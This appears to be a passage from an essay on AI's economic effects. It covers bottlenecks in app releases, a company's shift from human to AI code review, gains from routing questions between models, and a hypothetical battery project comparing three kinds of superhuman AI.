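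The fall from 17.3 to 1.3 probably exaggerates the bottleneck. AI may write more lines than necessary, and a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one release. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen while their total use in the first three months hadn't. Either many of the new apps are poor or people need time to find them. In both cases, writing apps quickly hasn't yet been enough to get more people to use them.

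### When AI reviews the AI

One company tried to remove such a bottleneck. In June 2025 its technology chief told a few hundred engineers that they had a year to double the number of pull requests each of them completed, with almost unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and found that the average number of pull requests per developer had risen to 2.09 times its earlier level after ten months. A more cautious estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI increased the number by a factor of 1.46.

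The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. AI helped much less with old code. Developers who adopted it submitted about 44% more pull requests for projects started since 2022, but only 12% more for older projects, and that smaller rise could have been chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

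Total pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company responded by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented less, and many simply approved the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human code. AI can therefore add to reviewers' work both by increasing the number of pull requests and by making each one take more rounds to review.

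This looks like substitution, but it is hard to tell how well it worked. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes didn't seem to need extra repairs soon after they went in. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a security hole or a design that becomes hard to maintain might not show up for years, and a company that has replaced much of its human review has fewer people who would notice.

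### Twenty-one models and a perfect selector

Models can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks in areas including coding, medicine and reasoning, with ten attempts at each question. They calculated that a perfect selector, which sends every question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, would have cut errors by an average of 54% compared with the best single model on each benchmark, at the same cost.

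That average gives equal weight to benchmarks on which the best model made hardly any errors. On one Python test, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.5%, which counts as an 80% cut in errors. Across all the benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, so the average error rate fell by about 36%.

A real selector would gain less because it has to guess which model to use. Imagine two models that each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 68, each is right on another 12 that the other gets wrong, and both are wrong on 8. A perfect selector would get 92 right. One that picked the correct model in three out of four disagreements would get 86, and one that chose at random would average 80, the same as either model alone. No selector could correctly answer the 8 questions that both models got wrong. Likewise, if every available model lacks lasting memory, choosing between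 them won't supply it.

The selector also helped least on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of longer computer tasks closer to real work. Accuracy rose from 40.8% to 49%, cutting errors by only 14%. Fowler and colleagues used one model for each whole task and think that switching partway through could help more. They also report an 82% cut in errors when every model makes ten attempts and a perfect judge picks the best answer. In their test, that cost about 55 times as much as using the best single model, not counting the cost of the judge. Most of the researchers work for Martian, a company that develops selectors of this kind, so an independent test of how much a real selector gains would be useful.

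### One battery, three superhuman systems

"Superhuman" AI could mean a set of specialists, a large staff of expert-level agents, or a single mind that is better than people at nearly everything. The staff would get most of its strength from the number and speed of its agents, and the single mind from the quality of its thinking. Nobody has built such a staff or such a mind, so the reasoning that follows uses made-up figures, not evidence.

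Suppose a company wants to develop and sell a cheaper home battery, which would normally take five years. The company needs a new design, deals with suppliers, a safety licence, a factory and customers. To show that the battery lasts, a laboratory must charge and empty it 1,000 times. At two hours each time, the test takes 83 days, so the company can run only four a year if each depends on the results of the last.

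The specialists might include programs for battery chemistry, factory layouts and predicting the price of lithium, each better than the best human expert in its field. People would decide what to ask them and how to combine the answers. If the programs did 80% of the work fifty times faster and the rest took as long as usual, the project would take about 13 months. After a year the company might have an excellent battery that was nearly ready to sell. It would have much less success with any part of the job that had no specialist program.

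The staff might be 10,000 agents, each as good as a top human expert in every field the project needs and ten times as fast. In a year they could do 100,000 person-years of thinking. They could explore hundreds of designs at once, test many batteries side by side, and prepare licence applications for every country. Even their weakest ability would be at expert level, so they would have fewer gaps than the specialists if they could coordinate. Groups of agents often coordinate badly. They would probably finish the battery within the year if the factory and the regulators could keep up, but they might all miss an idea that no human expert would have had.

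Even this staff might not count as a superintelligence by the standard of Genewein and colleagues, which requires beating a team of experts who work for ten years. Ten thousand agents working ten times as fast for one year would roughly equal a small version of that team, so they might only match it.

A single superior mind would need fewer attempts. It might pick the right chemistry at the start, or it might notice an early sign of wear that appears after a week of testing, so the company could run 52 rounds of tests in a year instead of four. It might also foresee the regulator's main objection and design the battery to avoid it. It would be limited mostly by things outside it, such as the time it takes to build a factory and customers' willingness to trust a new product.

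The best system therefore depends on the project. A large enough staff could translate a million unrelated documents about as well as the superior mind, because the work takes no great insight. A scientific problem that no expert has been able to solve is more likely to need the superior mind. If Bostrom is right about AI research, this difference might not last, because a staff that included thousands of expert AI researchers could spend the year trying to build a superior mind instead of the battery.
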